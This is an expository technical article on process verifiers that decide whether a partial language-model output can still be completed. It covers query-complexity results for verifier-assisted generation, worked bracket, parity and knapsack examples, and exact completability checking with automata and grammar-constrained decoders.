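# Process verifiers that decide whether a partial output can be completed, and their relation to process reward models

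## What does it mean for a partial output to be completable?

A process verifier is a function that judges a language model's output before the output is complete. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as a function that returns 1 if at least one continuation would turn the unfinished text into a valid output, and 0 otherwise. An unfinished text is completable if it has such a continuation and a dead end if it does not.

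The distinction matters for outputs that must meet a hard requirement, such as a program that has to compile or a data file that other software has to read. One wrong character can make such an output useless, and a model that makes a fatal mistake early will usually keep writing to the end.

### Generation as a walk down a tree

Language models write one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and each model has a finite vocabulary of them, typically tens of thousands. Given the user's prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The model in this role is the generator, and the tokens it has produced so far are the prefix.

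For a given prompt, all the texts that could arise in this way form a tree. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) builds this tree explicitly to compute bounds on how often a model's responses satisfy a given property. The root is the empty sequence. Each edge carries a token and its probability at that point, each node stands for the prefix along the path from the root, and the leaves are complete outputs. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that the generator produces that prefix. Generation follows a path from the root towards a leaf, and each token drawn rules out every branch that starts with a different token at that point.

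The constraint set A is the set of complete outputs that meet the requirement. It might contain all programs that compile, or all correct proofs of a theorem stated in the prompt. An outcome verifier is a function that judges only complete outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues use outcome verifiers throughout. Their verifiers read only the complete response and range from a simple string match to a second language model acting as judge.

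A process verifier checks whether a partial output can be completed, which an outcome verifier does not do even when it is run early. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that ordinary grammar and type checkers test whether a program is well formed as it stands, so they reject a program that only lacks its ending. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* with a grammar for sums. A number alone is a valid sum. A number followed by a plus sign is not valid, but adding another number would complete it. A plus sign followed by a number is not valid either, and nothing added to the end can make it valid. An outcome verifier rejects both invalid strings without distinguishing the one that can be completed from the one that can't.

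A partial output can also be completable when it seems to break a rule. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers the task of writing a sum of odd integers with an even total. The prefix `1+2` can be completed even though 2 is even, because more digits can follow, as in `1+221`. Once another plus sign follows, as in `1+2+`, the 2 is final and the prefix cannot be completed.

A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores the individual steps or prefixes of an output, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole output a single score. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have used PRMs to select among complete solutions, search through partial ones, and provide a training signal.

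Process reward models often learn from rollouts, which are sampled continuations of a prefix to the end. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the popular recipe of fitting a model to the results of many rollouts. A rollout that ends in a valid output proves that the prefix is completable, but a failed rollout doesn't prove that it isn't, since there may be a valid continuation that the generator didn't sample.

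### The definition

Write ss′ for the string s followed by the string s′. For a constraint set A, Botta and colleagues define a process verifier as the function V, from strings to 0 or 1, that satisfies:

V(s) = 1 if and only if there is a string s′ such that ss′ is in A.

A prefix s is completable if it has at least one valid continuation, however long or strange. The continuation may be empty, so a complete valid output counts as completable. The definition has no separate requirement that s be good so far, so a flaw in s matters only if it keeps every extension of s out of A.

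The paper calls this "a natural formalization of a 'process reward'" because it assigns a belief to a partial generation, and its related work section describes the verifier as a process reward model (PRM) with binary output. The verifier does have the form of a PRM, but the two may not measure the same thing, since a PRM usually estimates how likely a particular model is to succeed from the prefix rather than whether the prefix can be completed.

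V makes no mistakes by definition. Rohatgi and colleagues use "process verifier" more broadly, for anything that assesses the quality of partial generations, and they study only fallible ones. We use "process verifier" in this broad sense and call the perfect V a completability oracle.

Research on constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break a formal rule, uses the same test under other names. Mündler and colleagues describe a completion engine that decides whether a partial program belongs to the "prefix language" of a programming language. Bhat and colleagues call a prefix with a valid continuation viable, and Nagy and colleagues call it completable. The definitions are nearly the same, differing mainly in whether the continuation is a string of characters or of tokens.

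### Brackets of length six

For example, consider the Dyck language, which consists of all strings of brackets that open and close in properly nested order. Let A be the set of Dyck strings with six brackets, using round and curly brackets. Three pairs can be arranged in 5 ways, and each pair can be round or curly, so A has 5 × 8 = 40 members among the 4⁶ = 4,096 strings of that length. Botta and colleagues run experiments on the same language, with two kinds of bracket and length 32.

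The prefix `{(` is not in A, but it is completable in six ways: `{(())}`, `{({})}`, `{()()}`, `{(){}}`, `{()}()` and `{()}{}`.

In the string `{(}`, the curly bracket closes while the round one inside it is still open. No continuation can fix this, so V returns 0.

The prefix `{({(` contains no mismatched brackets, but it is also a dead end, because four brackets are open and only two positions remain. If A held the Dyck strings of length eight instead, the same prefix would be completable, for example as `{({()})}`. Completability therefore depends on both the prefix and the constraint set.

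In general, a prefix of length i with d brackets still open is completable exactly when every closing bracket so far matches its partner and d is at most 6 − i. Both conditions are clearly necessary. They are also sufficient, because i and d are either both even or both odd, so the number of positions left after closing every open bracket is even, and adjacent pairs such as `()` can fill them.

The overfull prefix also shows that completability differs from the validity of each step. The verifiers that Balcan and colleagues study check whether the latest step of an argument is a valid inference, given the problem and the earlier steps. They note that this formulation leaves open whether the argument makes progress towards an answer. A step-by-step check of the nesting rule would likewise accept each of the four brackets in `{({(`, even though the string has too little room left to close them.

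Applying the rule at every length shows how thin the completable part of the tree is:

| Length of prefix | All prefixes | Completable prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 32 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 40 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 40 |

Half of the one-bracket prefixes are completable, but fewer than one in a hundred of the full-length strings are valid. The number of completable prefixes stays at 40 in the last step because every completable prefix of length five has exactly one open bracket, and only one token closes it.

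### Two properties of the tree

Every extension of a dead end is also a dead end. Suppose s is a dead end but some extension su is completable. Then there is a string s′ with sus′ in A, so us′ completes s, which contradicts the assumption. It follows that every shorter prefix of a completable prefix is completable, so the completable prefixes form a connected tree that includes the root. A verdict of 0 therefore rules out a whole subtree. For example, the verdict on `{(}` rules out 64 strings of length six.

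Methods that steer generation by graded scores have to impose this property as a condition. Sequential Monte Carlo, for example, extends several partial outputs in parallel and reweights them along the way. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) assumes that if a partial sequence scores zero, so does everything that extends it, and *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states a similar requirement as a monotonicity constraint. The completability oracle satisfies this condition automatically. It also rejects every dead end, which the constraint does not require. If the final score is positive exactly on the members of A, the constraint forbids a zero on any completable prefix but allows a positive score on a dead end.

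The other property is that every unfinished completable prefix has at least one next token that keeps it completable. Let s be such a prefix and ss′ a valid output. Since s is unfinished, s′ is not empty and has a first token t. Then st is completable, because the rest of s′ completes it. There may be only one such token. For example, after `{({`, three brackets are open and three positions remain, so of the four possible next brackets only `}` keeps the prefix completable.

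When outputs vary in length, a string can be valid as it stands and also be the beginning of a longer valid string. Wadhwa and colleagues handle this by counting the end-of-sequence token as part of the output. No string without that token is then finished, so the same argument applies. Mündler and colleagues use a decoder that redraws the next token until it finds one that keeps the program completable or validly ends it. The search must stop because such a token always exists, provided the vocabulary includes all common single characters. They need this assumption because their continuations are strings of characters, which the tokens must be able to spell.

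Together, the two properties imply that an unfinished prefix is completable exactly when at least one of its one-token extensions is. A generator that starts from a completable root and takes only completable steps can never reach a dead end, which is why the oracle saves work. Without a length limit, however, the generator might never finish, because it could keep opening brackets forever and every prefix along the way would be completable. With six positions, it must reach A at the sixth step.

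### What the generator can produce

So far, whether a prefix is completable has not depended on the generator. Botta and colleagues, however, define constrained generation as producing a string that is in A and has non-zero probability under the generator, or reporting failure if no such string exists. Their definition of the oracle V depends only on A, so V can accept a prefix even if every valid continuation has zero probability under the generator.

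A stricter definition closes this gap. Let p(s) be the probability that the generator produces the complete output s. A prefix s has generator-relative completability if, for some string s′, ss′ is in A and p(ss′) > 0. This is ordinary completability with A restricted to the members the generator can produce, so both properties of the tree still hold, by the same proofs.

The length-three case of one of the paper's constructions shows how much the two notions can differ. Let A be the three-bit strings with an even number of ones: 000, 011, 101 and 110. The generator chooses its first two bits by fair coin flips, then picks the third to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret pair, say 10, where it makes the number even. The only valid output it can produce is therefore 101. But V(00) = 1, because 000 is in A. Every prefix of fewer than three bits is completable, since the last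 bit can always correct the count, so the oracle's answers on these prefixes don't reveal the secret pair. After 00, the generator always writes 1 and the oracle rejects 001, so a procedure that redraws the last bit until the oracle accepts would never stop.

Botta and colleagues recognize that a valid string may have probability zero under the generator. They use this to rule out the shortcut of ignoring the generator and always outputting zeros. The all-zeros string is in A, but the generator gives it probability zero unless the secret is itself all zeros. However, their definition of the verifier does not require a valid completion to have nonzero probability under the generator.

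With real language models, whether the difference matters depends largely on the sampling method. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that the softmax, the standard final operation of a model, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. If tokens are sampled directly from that distribution, and the length limit leaves enough room, the generator can in principle produce every member of A and the two notions coincide. But many sampling routines cut off the unlikely tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two common ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose that after `{({` a bracket model puts 95% of its probability on the two opening brackets. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9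 then removes `}`, the only token that can lead to a completion. The prefix is still completable in the published sense, but this generator can no longer complete it. Botta and colleagues use this threshold in some of their bracket experiments.

Anyone who knows the rules of a bracket language can work out completability from A, but the stricter notion, generator-relative completability, also requires knowing which long strings the generator can produce. Even so, a valid continuation with a probability of one in a trillion is enough to satisfy it. *GrammarRL* (2026) similarly notes that an admissible token under a grammar shows only that a valid completion exists, not how much probability the model gives to the valid completions that follow.

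## How much work does a perfect completability verdict save?

The completability oracle prevents a generator from wasting tokens after it enters a dead end. Botta and colleagues show that this saving, measured in calls to the generator, can grow exponentially with the length of the output. How widely the result applies depends on whether the oracle accounts for what the generator can produce and on how hard its verdicts are to compute.

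### Counting calls to the generator

In the paper's model, a procedure calls the generator by submitting a string. It gets back one token, drawn at random from the generator's next-token distribution for that string, but it does not see the probabilities. It may submit any string, including one the generator would never write by itself. Query complexity is the expected number of calls the procedure makes before it solves the task, averaged over the generator's draws and the procedure's own random choices. As before, solving the task means outputting a member of A that the generator can produce, or reporting failure if there is none. Calls to the verifier are free, and so is all other computation. (The paper's own term is "oracle complexity", because it treats the generator as an oracle too.)

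Rejection sampling needs only an outcome verifier. It calls the generator once per token until the output is complete, then checks whether the output is in A. If not, it discards the output and starts over. If the generator produces a valid output with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so the query complexity for outputs of D tokens is D/p.

Tokenwise rejection sampling needs a process verifier. It starts from a completable prefix s, draws one token t from the generator, and runs the verifier on st. If the verdict is 0, it discards t and draws again from the same distribution. If the verdict is 1, it appends t and moves to the next position. If the generator assigns total probability a to the next tokens that keep s completable, this position takes 1/a verifier calls on average.

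The six-bracket strings of the previous section show the difference. Suppose the generator picks each of the four brackets with probability 1/4. Only 40 of the 4,096 strings are valid, so rejection sampling needs 102.4 attempts of six calls each, or about 614 calls. For tokenwise rejection sampling, the cost of a position depends on how many of the four brackets keep the prefix completable:

- If no bracket is open, both opening brackets do, and the position takes 2 calls on average.
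- If a bracket is open and there is room for another pair, three of the four do, and the position takes 4/3 calls.
- If the open brackets need all the remaining positions, only one closing bracket does, and the position takes 4 calls.

Weighting these costs by how often the procedure meets each situation gives 406/27, or about 15 calls for the whole string.

Botta and colleagues prove an exponential gap on an even simpler task. The constraint set contains a single string of D zeros, and the generator chooses every bit by a fair coin flip. A complete string is correct with probability 1/2^D, so rejection sampling makes D × 2^D calls on average. With the oracle, each position takes two calls, because the oracle accepts 0 and rejects 1, and the total is 2D. The number of calls falls from 10,240 to 20 for D = 10, and from 20,971,520 to 40 for D = 20.

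This result, the paper's Proposition 1, compares two procedures but doesn't show that the task is hard. Anyone who knows A can write down D zeros without calling the generator, and that answer counts because a fair-coin generator gives every string a positive probability.

Tokenwise rejection sampling does not always need fewer calls, either. Suppose the first of ten bits is a fair coin flip. After a 1, every continuation is valid. After a 0, the second bit must also be 0, which the generator produces only once in a million draws, and the remaining bits can be anything. Rejection sampling uses ten calls per attempt and succeeds about half the time, so it needs about 20 calls on average. Tokenwise rejection sampling accepts an initial 0, since that prefix is completable, and then redraws the second bit until it gets a 0, which takes about a million calls. This happens half the time, so the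 average is about 500,000 calls.

A sampler that can read the generator's probabilities needs to draw only once for each token. It removes the tokens that the oracle rejects, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. However, it then starts half of its outputs with 00, far more often than the generator would. Backtracking is another option, which Botta and colleagues consider as a way to get a sampler "unstuck".

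### A string hidden in the generator

Theorem 1 of the paper proves a lower bound for every possible procedure, so it is a much stronger kind of result than Proposition 1. It uses the parity task from the previous section with D bits instead of three, so the generator's built-in secret has D − 1 bits. As before, the only valid string the generator can produce is the secret followed by the bit that makes the number of ones even.

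There are 2^(D−1) possible secrets, and the procedure is not given the correct one. If it had the secret, it could write the answer without making any calls.

The proof starts with a deterministic procedure and a secret chosen uniformly at random. If the procedure submits a string shorter than D − 1 bits, it gets a fair coin flip whatever the secret is, so it gains no information. If it submits a string of exactly D − 1 bits, the reply shows whether that string is the secret. A miss eliminates one candidate and leaves all the others equally likely. The procedure can therefore do no better than try the candidates one at a time.

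Yao's minimax principle (1977) extends lower bounds for deterministic procedures to randomised ones. If every deterministic procedure makes at least c calls on average against a random secret, then every randomised procedure makes at least c calls in expectation against some secret, which may depend on the procedure.

Botta and colleagues conclude that the expected number of calls is at least 2^(D−1), which is about twice the correct bound. There are N = 2^(D−1) candidates, and a random secret is equally likely to be at any position in the search order, so the procedure finds it after (N + 1)/2 calls on average. It can skip the last call, because only one candidate remains after N − 1 misses, and this lowers the average to exactly (N + 1)/2 − 1/N. A procedure that tries the candidates in random order achieves this average for every secret, and by Yao's principle no procedure can guarantee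 a lower one.

When D = 2, the secret is a single bit, and submitting 0 settles whether it is 0 or 1. One call is therefore enough, but the theorem as stated requires two. For D = 10 the correct figure is about 256.5 calls instead of 512, and for D = 20 it is about 262,144.5 instead of 524,288. The paper's informal remark on the proof describes a fixed search order in which the secret comes last. That search does take roughly 2^(D−1) calls, but it is the worst case for a deterministic search, and a random order avoids it. The main conclusion still holds, since each additional bit roughly doubles the number of calls.

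Real language models aren't deliberately built with such a secret, but Botta and colleagues consider the obstacle plausible in practice because models often behave unpredictably on improbable strings, and long outputs are more likely to contain them. Their argument applies to a generator that the procedure can only sample from. Someone with a model's weights has more information, though the weights don't make its behaviour on rare strings easy to predict.

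*On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses a hidden random seed, to prove an exponential lower bound on the number of mistakes made by query-limited generators that have no verifier.

### Can the oracle find the hidden string?

Botta and colleagues add that a perfect process verifier makes constrained generation easy, because |Σ|D calls are enough to generate D tokens from a vocabulary of |Σ| tokens. At each position, the procedure runs the verifier on every possible next token and takes one that it accepts. Such a token always exists, so after D positions the procedure has a member of A. A string of 20 bits takes at most 40 calls. An output of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take 50 million, which is one reason to let the generator propose likely tokens first.

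These are calls to the verifier. The procedure never calls the generator, so its query complexity in the paper's sense is zero. But the task requires an output that the generator can produce, and the procedure has no information about the generator. The verifier can't provide any, because the paper defines V using only A.

On the parity task, this gap usually makes generation fail, as the three-bit case suggested. V accepts every prefix shorter than D bits, so a procedure that tries 0 before 1 at each position ends with D zeros, which the generator can produce for only one of the possible secrets. Tokenwise rejection sampling gets past the last bit only if the generator's coin flips happen to match the secret, which has probability 1/512 when D = 10.

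The procedure has access to A, and V is a fixed function of A, so the procedure can compute every verdict itself. Any procedure that uses V can therefore be replaced by one that makes the same calls to the generator without using V, so the corrected lower bound for Theorem 1 also holds with the verifier.

This follows from the paper's definitions, and it limits the abstract's claim that access to a verifier can make an information-theoretically intractable problem tractable. For the parity task, the claim holds only for an oracle for generator-relative completability. The generator can produce only one valid string, so this oracle accepts exactly the prefixes of that string. Testing a 0 at each of the first D − 1 positions reveals the secret in D − 1 verdicts, and parity then determines the last bit. Tokenwise rejection sampling with the same oracle takes two calls at each of the first D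 − 1 positions and one at the last, or 2D − 1 in total.

The table gives the expected number of generator calls for both tasks.

| Task and procedure | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros: rejection sampling | 10,240 | 20,971,520 |
| All zeros: tokenwise rejection sampling with the oracle | 20 | 40 |
| Parity: rejection sampling | 5,120 | 10,485,760 |
| Parity: trying secrets in random order | about 256.5 | about 262,144.5 |
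| Parity: tokenwise rejection sampling, oracle defined by A alone | infinite | infinite |
| Parity: tokenwise rejection sampling, generator-relative oracle | 19 | 39 |

An oracle defined by A alone does provide information when A is unknown. Suppose the only valid output is a 20-bit password that the procedure doesn't know. Finding it takes about 524,000 guesses on average with an outcome verifier, because each wrong guess eliminates only one string, but 20 verdicts with the completability oracle, because each verdict settles one bit. In Theorem 1, however, the secret is in the generator, which this kind of oracle can't access.

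The |Σ|D claim is correct whenever the generator gives every member of A a positive probability, as in the all-zeros task, because the two notions of completability then coincide. Otherwise, the procedure needs the generator-relative oracle, which someone has to build. A builder who can only sample from the parity generator faces the same exponential search, because D − 1 verdicts from the finished oracle would reveal the secret. But the builder would have to search only once and could then answer any number of later requests with little computation.

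### A constraint that is hard to satisfy

In Theorem 2, the difficulty comes from the constraint set. The theorem uses subset sum, a form of the knapsack problem. Given D non-negative whole numbers, called weights, and a target c, the task is to find a selection of the weights that adds up to exactly c. This problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm.

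To reduce knapsack to this generation task, represent a selection as a string of D bits, with a 1 for each weight it includes, and let A be the set of strings whose selected weights add up to c. Checking whether a string is in A takes only some addition. Use any generator that gives every string of D bits a positive probability, such as one that flips fair coins. A procedure that solves this task outputs a correct selection whenever there is one and reports failure otherwise, so it solves the knapsack problem. A polynomial-time procedure for every task of this kind would therefore solve knapsack in polynomial time.

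The task is hard because of the computing time it takes, not the number of queries. Since the generator is known to be able to produce every string, the procedure can search through all the selections without making any calls, even if it has no verifier.

The completability oracle makes the search trivial. Suppose the weights are 3, 5, 6 and 7 and the target is 14. The oracle accepts the empty prefix, so a solution exists. It rejects the prefix 0, because 5, 6 and 7 alone cannot make 14, so the solution must include the 3. It rejects 10, because 6 and 7 cannot make the remaining 11, so the solution must include the 5. It rejects 110, because 7 cannot make the remaining 6. That leaves 111, and since 3, 5 and 6 add up to 14, the last bit is 0. If the target is 17, the oracle rejects the empty prefix, because no selection of these weights adds up to 17, and the search ends there.

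To judge the empty prefix, the oracle must therefore solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a solution exists. To judge a longer prefix, it must decide whether the remaining weights can make up the rest of the target, which is a smaller knapsack problem. A program that solves the generation task can also serve as the oracle if it is run on the remaining weights and the remaining target. Each problem can be solved with a modest number of calls to a solver for the other, so using the oracle moves the difficulty of the task into the verdicts without reducing it. With a fair-coin generator, tokenwise rejection sampling finds a solution in at most 2D oracle calls on average, or 40 for D = 20, but in the worst case each verdict is as hard to compute as the original problem.

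Results of this form are common in complexity theory. Botta and colleagues compare their approach to Turing reductions, in which a theorist assumes a subroutine for one problem and works out which other problems it would make easy. The assumption is useful if someone can supply the subroutine. For knapsack, dynamic programming can supply it when the target is not too large. It tabulates which totals the remaining weights can reach from each position, and the finished table is a completability oracle. With 20 weights and a target of 1,000, the table has about 21,000 entries. It becomes unmanageable only when the target is enormous, for example when it has as many digits as there are weights. Botta and colleagues also mention instances that are easy at any size. If each weight is at least as large as the sum of all the smaller ones, a greedy method that considers the largest weight first solves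 the problem in linear time. An exact oracle can therefore need little computation for particular constraints even when it is intractable for the general class they belong to. The bracket language, where counting open brackets is enough, is another such case.

### What the count leaves out

Botta and colleagues defend query complexity as one important measure of efficiency among several. Many language model providers charge per generated token, so query complexity tracks what a user pays. When a model writes a single sequence and all else is equal, it also tracks computation and time, because each token requires one pass through the model. They do not claim their conclusions carry over to elapsed time.

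Parallel hardware is the main reason that using fewer tokens might not save time. Rejection sampling can run many attempts at once, while tokenwise rejection sampling must accept each token before drawing the next. On the all-zeros task with D = 10, a machine that generates 1,024 strings in parallel finishes in ten steps, with a 63% chance that at least one is correct. Tokenwise rejection sampling needs an average of 20 sequential draws. The batch is faster, although it uses about 500 times as many tokens. For D = 20, the same chance of success would require more than a million parallel copies, so parallel hardware can offset the exponential growth in attempts only for short outputs.

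Botta and colleagues acknowledge that batching makes rejection sampling faster than the count suggests, but argue that a busy provider has no spare capacity to duplicate every request, because other users' requests already fill its machines. This is a fair point about large commercial services, but it applies less to someone running a model on hardware that would otherwise sit idle.

The count can also overstate the computation that tokenwise rejection sampling needs. Each redraw from the same prefix counts as a new call, but one pass through a real model yields the probabilities of all next tokens. A program that stores them can redraw with almost no further computation. The all-zeros task would then take D passes instead of 2D. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open how verifier-guided generation compares when the measure of computation accounts for parallelisation and caching.

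The largest omission is the compute that the verdicts take. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues report that scoring each candidate token with a reward model during generation adds significant overhead. Whether the oracle still saves compute depends on how rare valid outputs are. Suppose a verdict takes as much compute as a call to the generator, and count each as one unit. On the all-zeros task with D = 10, tokenwise rejection sampling then takes 40 units and rejection sampling 11,264, so the oracle still saves most of the compute. But suppose an output has 1,000 tokens and the generator produces a valid one half of the time. Rejection sampling needs two attempts on average, with one verdict each, for a total of 2,002 units. Tokenwise rejection sampling needs at least 1,000 calls and 1,000 verdicts, or 2,000 units, even if the oracle never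 rejects a token. The oracle then saves at most 2 units, and any rejections could make tokenwise rejection sampling use more compute than rejection sampling.

A verifier that needs little compute changes this calculation, and in their experiments Botta and colleagues use a very small trained one that reads the generator's internal representations. Query complexity also leaves out the resources needed to train the verifier. Rohatgi and colleagues say future work should aim for a theory of process verifiers that accounts for how hard they are to train.

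## When can completability be decided exactly?

A completability oracle saves work only if its verdicts can be computed, and a verdict of 0 is harder to establish than a verdict of 1. One valid continuation proves that a prefix is completable, but proving that it is a dead end requires ruling out every continuation, and there may be infinitely many. Even with only ten positions left and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations, too many to check one by one.

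Exact oracles avoid this search by reducing the prefix to a summary that contains everything the rest of the output depends on. The minimum size of that summary varies widely between constraints.

### Constraints that need a fixed amount of memory

For the simplest constraints, the summary is one of a fixed number of states. A finite automaton reads a string one character at a time, and each new state depends only on the current state and the character just read. A string is valid if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

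Take prices that consist of one or more digits, a point and exactly two more digits, such as `3.50` or `120.00`. Six states are enough:

| State | Example prefix | Next state after a digit | Next state after a point | Fewest characters to a valid price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (empty) | Whole | Failed | 4 |
| Whole | `12` | Whole | Point | 3 |
| Point | `12.` | Tenths | Failed | 2 |
| Tenths | `12.5` | Cents | Failed | 1 |
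| Cents (accepting) | `12.50` | Failed | Failed | 0 |
| Failed | `12..` | Failed | Failed | none |

To find the completable prefixes, we mark the accepting state, Cents, and work backwards. A digit leads from Tenths to Cents, so we mark Tenths. A digit leads from Point to Tenths, so we mark Point, and we continue in the same way to Whole and Start. Failed leads only to itself, so it stays unmarked. A prefix is completable exactly when it leaves the automaton in a marked state, because its valid continuations are exactly the strings that take the automaton from that state to Cents. We do the marking once per constraint, and each new character then requires one table lookup.

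In this automaton, the only unmarked state is the one for strings that have already broken a rule. Adding a second rule can leave other states unmarked too. Suppose a price may also have at most six characters. An automaton for both rules has to track the price state and the number of characters so far. The prefix `1234` breaks neither rule, but it needs three more characters and has room for only two, so the backward search never marks its state.

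The method is exact for every constraint that a finite automaton can express, but the automaton may be too large to build. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (Su and Zhang, 2026) works out how the number of states grows for several constraints. An automaton that checks whether a sum is divisible by q needs only q states, one for each remainder. But suppose an output has to list k multiple-choice answers, with four options each, and then repeat them in the same order. The automaton's state has to record all k answers, so it needs at least 4ᵏ states, which is more than a million for k = 10. Grammars for this constraint also grow exponentially. With k = 10, a grammar-based decoder that Su and Zhang measured took 8.24 seconds per query and used 4.11 GiB of memory.

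This limit applies to automata and grammars. Completability itself is easy to decide here, because a program that can reread the prefix only has to compare each answer after the k-th with the one k places earlier and check that there are no more than 2k answers. Su and Zhang's own decoder, which serves diffusion language models that fill in positions in any order, likewise stores the constraint as k separate equalities.

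### Nested structure

No finite automaton can check brackets that nest to unlimited depth, because it would have to count without limit. Context-free grammars, whose rules build larger expressions from smaller ones, can describe such nesting. They cover data formats like JSON and most of the syntax of programming languages. The corresponding machine is a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to a finite set of states so that it can store a symbol for each opening bracket and remove one for each closing bracket.

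An incremental parser updates such a summary as the text arrives. Bhat and colleagues use a grammar of sums that also allows brackets. The parser rejects a closing bracket after `1`, because the stack is empty, but accepts one after `(1`.

Checking that a parser has not yet failed decides completability exactly only if every rule in the grammar can produce a finite text. If the only rule for a list makes it an opening bracket, an item and another list, no finite text satisfies the rule, but a parser might still follow it after an opening bracket. Backward marking solves this problem too. It first marks the grammar symbols that have a rule made up only of characters, then repeatedly marks those that have a rule made up only of characters and marked symbols. When no more symbols can be marked, every rule that uses an unmarked symbol is deleted. A parser that tracks all the partial readings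 of the prefix, as the standard Earley algorithm does, then accepts exactly the completable prefixes.

### Two kinds of error

Many practical checkers only approximate the oracle. Nagy and colleagues call a checker sound if every prefix it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable prefix. The oracle is both sound and complete. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) uses "sound" differently, for a verifier that rejects only partial outputs with no valid completion, which Nagy and colleagues would call complete.

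An unsound checker lets the generator into dead ends, where it wastes tokens and may reach its limit without producing anything usable. A correct check of the complete text can still reject an invalid output, and Nagy and colleagues prove that their decoder returns only valid outputs even when the prefix checker is unsound.

An incomplete checker makes some valid outputs unreachable. If a price checker rejected any fourth digit before the decimal point, the generator would still produce only valid prices, but it could never write `1200.00`. Nagy and colleagues prove that with a complete checker, every valid output the generator could produce under top-p or top-k sampling remains possible, with at least its original probability.

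Incompleteness can also leave the generator stuck, when a checker accepts a prefix that has a valid completion but then wrongly rejects every extension of it. Mündler and colleagues avoid this by building an automaton for a smaller set of valid programs and accepting exactly the prefixes of programs in that set. The generator then cannot produce some valid programs, but every accepted prefix can be extended to a complete program that the checker accepts.

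### Tokens that cross the grammar's boundaries

Grammars are usually written in terms of terminals, such as numbers, keywords and brackets, which a component called a lexer assembles from characters. The generator's tokens need not match these units. As Bhat and colleagues note, one token may contain the keyword `true`, only its first three letters, or a closing brace together with a closing square bracket. It may also be unclear whether a terminal has ended. A `1` may be a complete number or the start of `12`, depending on the next character.

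A decoder could test every token in the vocabulary by running the lexer and parser on its characters, but this would take seconds per step, and a practical system has only milliseconds. Fast decoders instead prepare tables in advance, and errors arise in that preparation. Bhat and colleagues report that Park, Zhou and D'Antoni examined published grammar decoders in 2025 and found that some produced strings outside the grammar, some blocked tokens they should have allowed, and some never finished preparing their tables, even for simple grammars.

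Park and colleagues' own algorithm, GreatGramma, builds a table in advance with entries for each token at each position inside an unfinished terminal. An entry lists the terminals that the token completes, followed by one terminal that could come next. Suppose the text ends in the middle of a number. The token `+` ends the number and starts a plus sign, so the entry is "number, plus". The parser can read this sequence whatever is on its stack, so the decoder always allows the token. For a closing bracket, the entry is "number, closing bracket", which is acceptable only if a bracket is open, so the decoder has to check the stack during generation. An entry with two numbers in a row can never be part of a sum, so the decoder drops it in advance.

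Bhat and colleagues proved that a corrected version of this algorithm is sound and complete, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Starting from a completable prefix, the corrected algorithm allows a token exactly when some further sequence of tokens leads to a valid output, and it allows the output to end exactly when the text is already valid.

The completeness proof follows an arbitrary valid output token by token and shows that the checker never blocks the next token. Soundness is harder to prove. Some sequence of terminals leads to acceptance from any state the parser has reached, but the generator must also be able to write those terminals from its current position, which may be in the middle of a word. The proof therefore inserts whitespace between terminals so that each one ends cleanly before the next begins.

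While working on the proof, Bhat and colleagues found an error in the published algorithm. It allowed the output to end whenever a terminal's automaton was in its start state, since an empty text may end there. But an automaton can return to its start state in the middle of a terminal. For example, if a terminal can be `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on, its automaton returns to the start state after reading `ab`, so the algorithm allowed the output to end after `ab` even though the terminal was unfinished. Adding a separate start state fixes the error.

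The theorem requires that every individual character be a token, that the lexer and parser have no dead states, and that whitespace can separate any two terminals without changing what the parser does. The last condition may fail for Python and YAML, where indentation carries meaning. Anyone who applies the theorem to a new grammar has to prove that it meets these conditions, as Bhat and colleagues did for a simple JSON-like language.

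### Outputs that run out of room

The theorem allows completions of any length, but real systems stop after a fixed number of tokens. In the price example, the generator could use all of them on digits before the decimal point. If A contains only the valid outputs that fit within the limit, a prefix that leaves too few tokens to finish is a dead end, as in the six-bracket example.

*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decoder that takes the token limit into account. It uses the distance to acceptance, which is the smallest number of further tokens that would complete the output. Before generation, a program computes the fewest tokens each terminal needs, then finds the shortest route to acceptance from each combination of parser state and stack, up to a maximum stack height. If K tokens remain, including the one about to be chosen, the decoder keeps a candidate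 only if the distance after it is at most K − 1.

Suppose each character of a price is one token and the limit is six tokens. After `123`, three tokens remain. The decoder rejects another digit because it would leave two tokens and a distance of three. It accepts a point, which would leave two tokens and a distance of two, and any two digits then complete the price.

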